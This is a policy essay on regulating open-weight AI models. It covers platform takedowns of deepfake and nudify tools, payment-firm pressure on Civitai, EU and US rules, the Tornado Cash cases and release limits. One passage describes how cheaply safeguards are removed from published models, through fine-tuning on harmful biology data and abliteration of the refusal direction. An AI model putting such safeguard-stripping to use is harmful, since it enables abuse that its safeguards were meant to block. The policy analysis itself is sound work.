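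### What Hugging Face and GitHub removed

In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher retrained an open language model on posts from 4chan's politics board. He called it GPT-4chan, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating model marketplaces* that three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it on the site. The staff later blocked access completely, but anyone who had already downloaded the model kept it.

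Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case at the time. It has since written one that covers models, and it also removes models that breach their own licences. A host can therefore enforce a licence condition within a day, even if no court has tested it. But it can also enforce a bad condition. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice because the licence of one component banned political activities, although satire of a head of state is legitimate in many countries. GitHub had received a similar demand from the Chinese authorities in 2021, and many of the projects named in it stayed online in Europe.

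GitHub has dealt with face-swapping tools since at least 2018, when it briefly limited one popular program to logged-in users. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women. Other people had reconstructed the program and posted it after its creator withdrew it. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies on GitHub in autumn 2023.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) set out a broader rule that would bar projects that are designed for, or encourage, making intimate images without consent or spreading disinformation. In the public comments on GitHub, the developer of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab wrote that his project was due for removal in three days and would need a new host. A commenter also warned that removals would drive developers underground and leave researchers with nothing to train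 deepfake detectors on.

A few months later Deep-Live-Cam, which puts a stranger's face on live video using a single photograph, briefly became the top trending project on GitHub, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*. Ecosyste.ms lists it with more than 76,000 stars and 11,000 forks. Under its rule, GitHub judges a project by its purpose and how it presents itself, so a general tool can stay even if some users abuse it. That protects honest developers, but it also lets an uploader avoid removal by describing a project carefully.

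Hosts also sometimes remove software they should have kept. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program once lawyers had examined the claim, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. Marten's security testers would have reason to worry about a host that removes software before checking whether a complaint is valid.

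### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai sells memberships and Buzz, a currency that users spend on generating images, which gave payment firms leverage over it. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes Civitai's first concessions, which included making content about real people harder to find and ending payments for it. Despite these concessions, users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

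The same month, Civitai banned every model made to imitate a real person. It blamed payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Wagner and Cetinic had surveyed 221,304 of the site's models and add-ons and found that 33,804, or 15%, imitated real people. Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

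Payment firms can act quickly because a site that depends on cards has little choice but to comply. For the same reason, people outside the firms have little say in what they prohibit. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, where the case for removal was much weaker. Payment firms have no influence over people who give models away.

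### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users copied the models during that time. They organised on the chat service Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If that figure is comparable with Wagner and Cetinic's, about one in seven of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face.

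Others went to a site that archives models hosts delete. Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 working links to models that people had shared, directly or through guides, on a 4chan board for fake sexual images. Publishers described 1,451 of the linked models as sexual, and nearly all of those links led to one public archive. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted 99.6% of the archive's models, and 63% had since disappeared from their original site at least once. Roughly 900 models were therefore still available after disappearing from the site that first hosted them. The sample contains only working links, so it cannot be used to estimate how many deleted models were permanently lost.

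Removal did make these models somewhat harder to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments from another 4chan board. Mentions of models, guides and similar resources rose in July and August 2025, possibly because sharing had moved there from Civitai. One user complained that since the ban people had to make new celebrity models privately, and that he could not find the two he wanted. The community's guides offered 156 add-ons imitating 141 women, a tiny fraction of what Civitai had hosted. Anyone who could not find a model had to learn to make one or use a commercial service, since other users answered very few requests for images.

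The ban does less to protect victims who are not famous. Cui and colleagues classified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos and estimated that 56% showed people who were not celebrities. Older methods needed about 20 photographs of a person to train an add-on, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Newer tools need only one photograph and a general model, so deleting every model of a named person doesn't protect a schoolgirl whose classmate has her picture.

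Commercial "nudify" services, which make the images for people without technical skill, are easier to restrict because they need customers, payments and somewhere to advertise. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. On Reddit, most mentions of these apps included a referral link that earned the poster credits. When the most-mentioned app changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel rewards, mentions of it fell sharply, though some users moved to rivals.

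### What the EU asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of its rules. The exemption does not cover systems that the Act bans, systems that must tell people they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content, or high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. They normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights under an open licence is exempt from this requirement, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Every developer of such a model must also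 test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterward.

Someone who alters a model can become a provider too, with a provider's duties for the change. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the line at one third of the computation that went into the original model. Removing a safeguard takes nowhere near that much. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens and then attacked it with 300 million tokens of biology. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens when the model stays the same size, so the attack used

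300 million / 550 billion, or about 0.05%,

of the original computation. It would have had to be about 600 times larger to reach the line. Undoing trained refusals takes far less, and Abliteration's method of finding and deleting the part of a model that refuses needs hardly any training at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, since the modifications that matter most for safety are among the cheapest.

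The threshold serves a purpose because thousands of companies retrain models to answer customers or summarise documents, and a much lower threshold would make them all providers. The Commission could instead define a provider by the effect of a change, so that anyone who publishes a model with its refusals removed has a provider's duties. Regulators would then have to test models instead of counting the calculations used to retrain them, and anonymous uploaders could still ignore the duties.

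The Act also doesn't clearly classify sites like Hugging Face, which, as Gorwa and Veale point out, neither develop the models nor use them. Treating such a site as a distributor would conflict with EU rules limiting a host's liability for what its users upload. Regulators can still order the site to take down a dangerous model.

### A ban on one use

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned "nudification" apps, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to an operator even if somebody else trained the model, and regardless of how much computation anyone spent on changing it. It also covers open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them does not extend to banned practices.

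The authorities can see much of what a nudify service needs, including its website, advertisements and payment account. A person who makes the same images at home for himself needs none of these. The ban can therefore close services that let anyone abuse a photograph for a few cents, but it is much harder to enforce against hobbyists with their own graphics cards. Some hobbyists keep close track of the law. Medeiros and colleagues quote users who moved their material to private groups on the messaging app Session because they believed American law did not cover it there.

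### The American position

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to build safeguards into their models. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. The White House showed AI companies the details in August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, describes the checks as voluntary and limited to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities jumped.

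The exemption's exact scope is uncertain. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says it covers models made by US companies, while Wright wrote in September that it covered all open-source models. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the choice of models as still unclear. On either reading, the government checks models that their developers can still withdraw but exempts models that can't be withdrawn.

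The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images when victims ask. Medeiros and colleagues note that the law doesn't apply to people who build the tools, teach others to use them or request the images.

California and New York regulate the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes similar demands of companies above the same revenue line, with 72 hours to report an incident. A company as large as Meta does not escape these laws by publishing its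 weights. But they are mostly about what a developer plans and discloses, so neither gives it a way to control downloaded copies. Marten would be far too small to have these duties, and so would almost anyone who strips a model and uploads it. (California's vetoed SB 1047 had also stopped at the copies a developer controls.)

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash is a test case for how far the law can go against software that its developers cannot stop. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes many people's deposits so that an observer cannot tell whose money is being withdrawn. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts.

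On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. GitHub removed the code and suspended developers' accounts, and companies that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash's contracts. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept accepting deposits. That September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it.

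Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for them. The law let the Treasury block foreign property, and the court held that smart contracts nobody could alter or control were not property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

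Prosecutors charged the developers instead. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Much of the case concerned things the founders did run, such as the website most people used to access the contracts. In 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. It rejected his argument that he was not responsible for what others did with software that ran by itself, and he appealed.

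The sanctions worked against companies with something to lose, much as payment firms' pressure did against Civitai. They probably damaged Tornado Cash more than similar measures would damage a model. A mixer hides each user among the others, so when honest users leave, the criminals who stay are easier to trace. A stripped copy of Marten works equally well however few people use it.

The prosecutions matter more for AI developers. If courts generally followed the Dutch approach, Marten's maintainers might risk prison for what strangers do with a published model, and many would stop publishing. If courts follow the New York verdict, the risk falls mainly on people who run a service. Someone who sells access to a stripped model would then face more legal risk than someone who only uploads the weights, even though the upload is harder to undo.

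### Regulating use or limiting release

The case for regulating use is that a rule against fraud restricts a fraudster without restricting a hospital that uses the same model. The rule also applies whichever model the fraudster chose and wherever its developer lives, which matters because a country cannot stop foreign developers from publishing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites DeepSeek's R1, built despite American limits on exports of advanced chips to China, as an example of how little one country's restrictions may achieve.

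The strongest objection to relying on rules about use is that they mostly operate after the harm. Police can close a nudify service and protect its future victims, but they can't undo the release of a pathogen. They also have to find the offender, who may be anonymous or abroad. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught, but terrorists may not care if they are.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want to limit the release of the most capable systems. They propose three tiers of access, run by public bodies rather than developers. Anyone could download models for learning, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and vetted organisations alone could use the strongest, only through a service that records what they do. They argue mainly that a developer loses control over each copy it gives away. They add that tests of the original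 are a poor guide to the retrained and merged versions that people later circulate.

Their scheme sorts systems into tiers by what they can do, how independently they act, what damage they could cause in their field and how people will use them. The highest of the four scores sets the tier. This would be awkward for Marten, because an assistant that works for hours without supervision could land in the top tier even if its model is mediocre. But independence comes largely from the program around a model, and anyone can build such a program around weights from the lowest tier.

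A stronger objection to release limits than this practical one is that a national limit has the same weakness as one developer's restraint. Attackers can turn to a rival's model, and the leading open-weight models now come from China. An American limit would mainly deprive American users and small firms of domestic models. Toh and Jain acknowledge that a 2024 report by a US government agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. But the report also advised the government to prepare to act as models improved, and they have improved a great deal since then.

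The disagreement narrows when each side says which harm it means. For fake nude pictures, limiting release comes too late, because good enough models are already on thousands of computers. A ban on services can still prevent many cases. For help with a biological weapon, a rule on use adds almost nothing to the law against murder, so the decision to publish the weights matters far more. Hacking is the hardest case, because defenders need the same models, the damage is often repairable, and a copy of the next release with its safeguards removed may appear within weeks.
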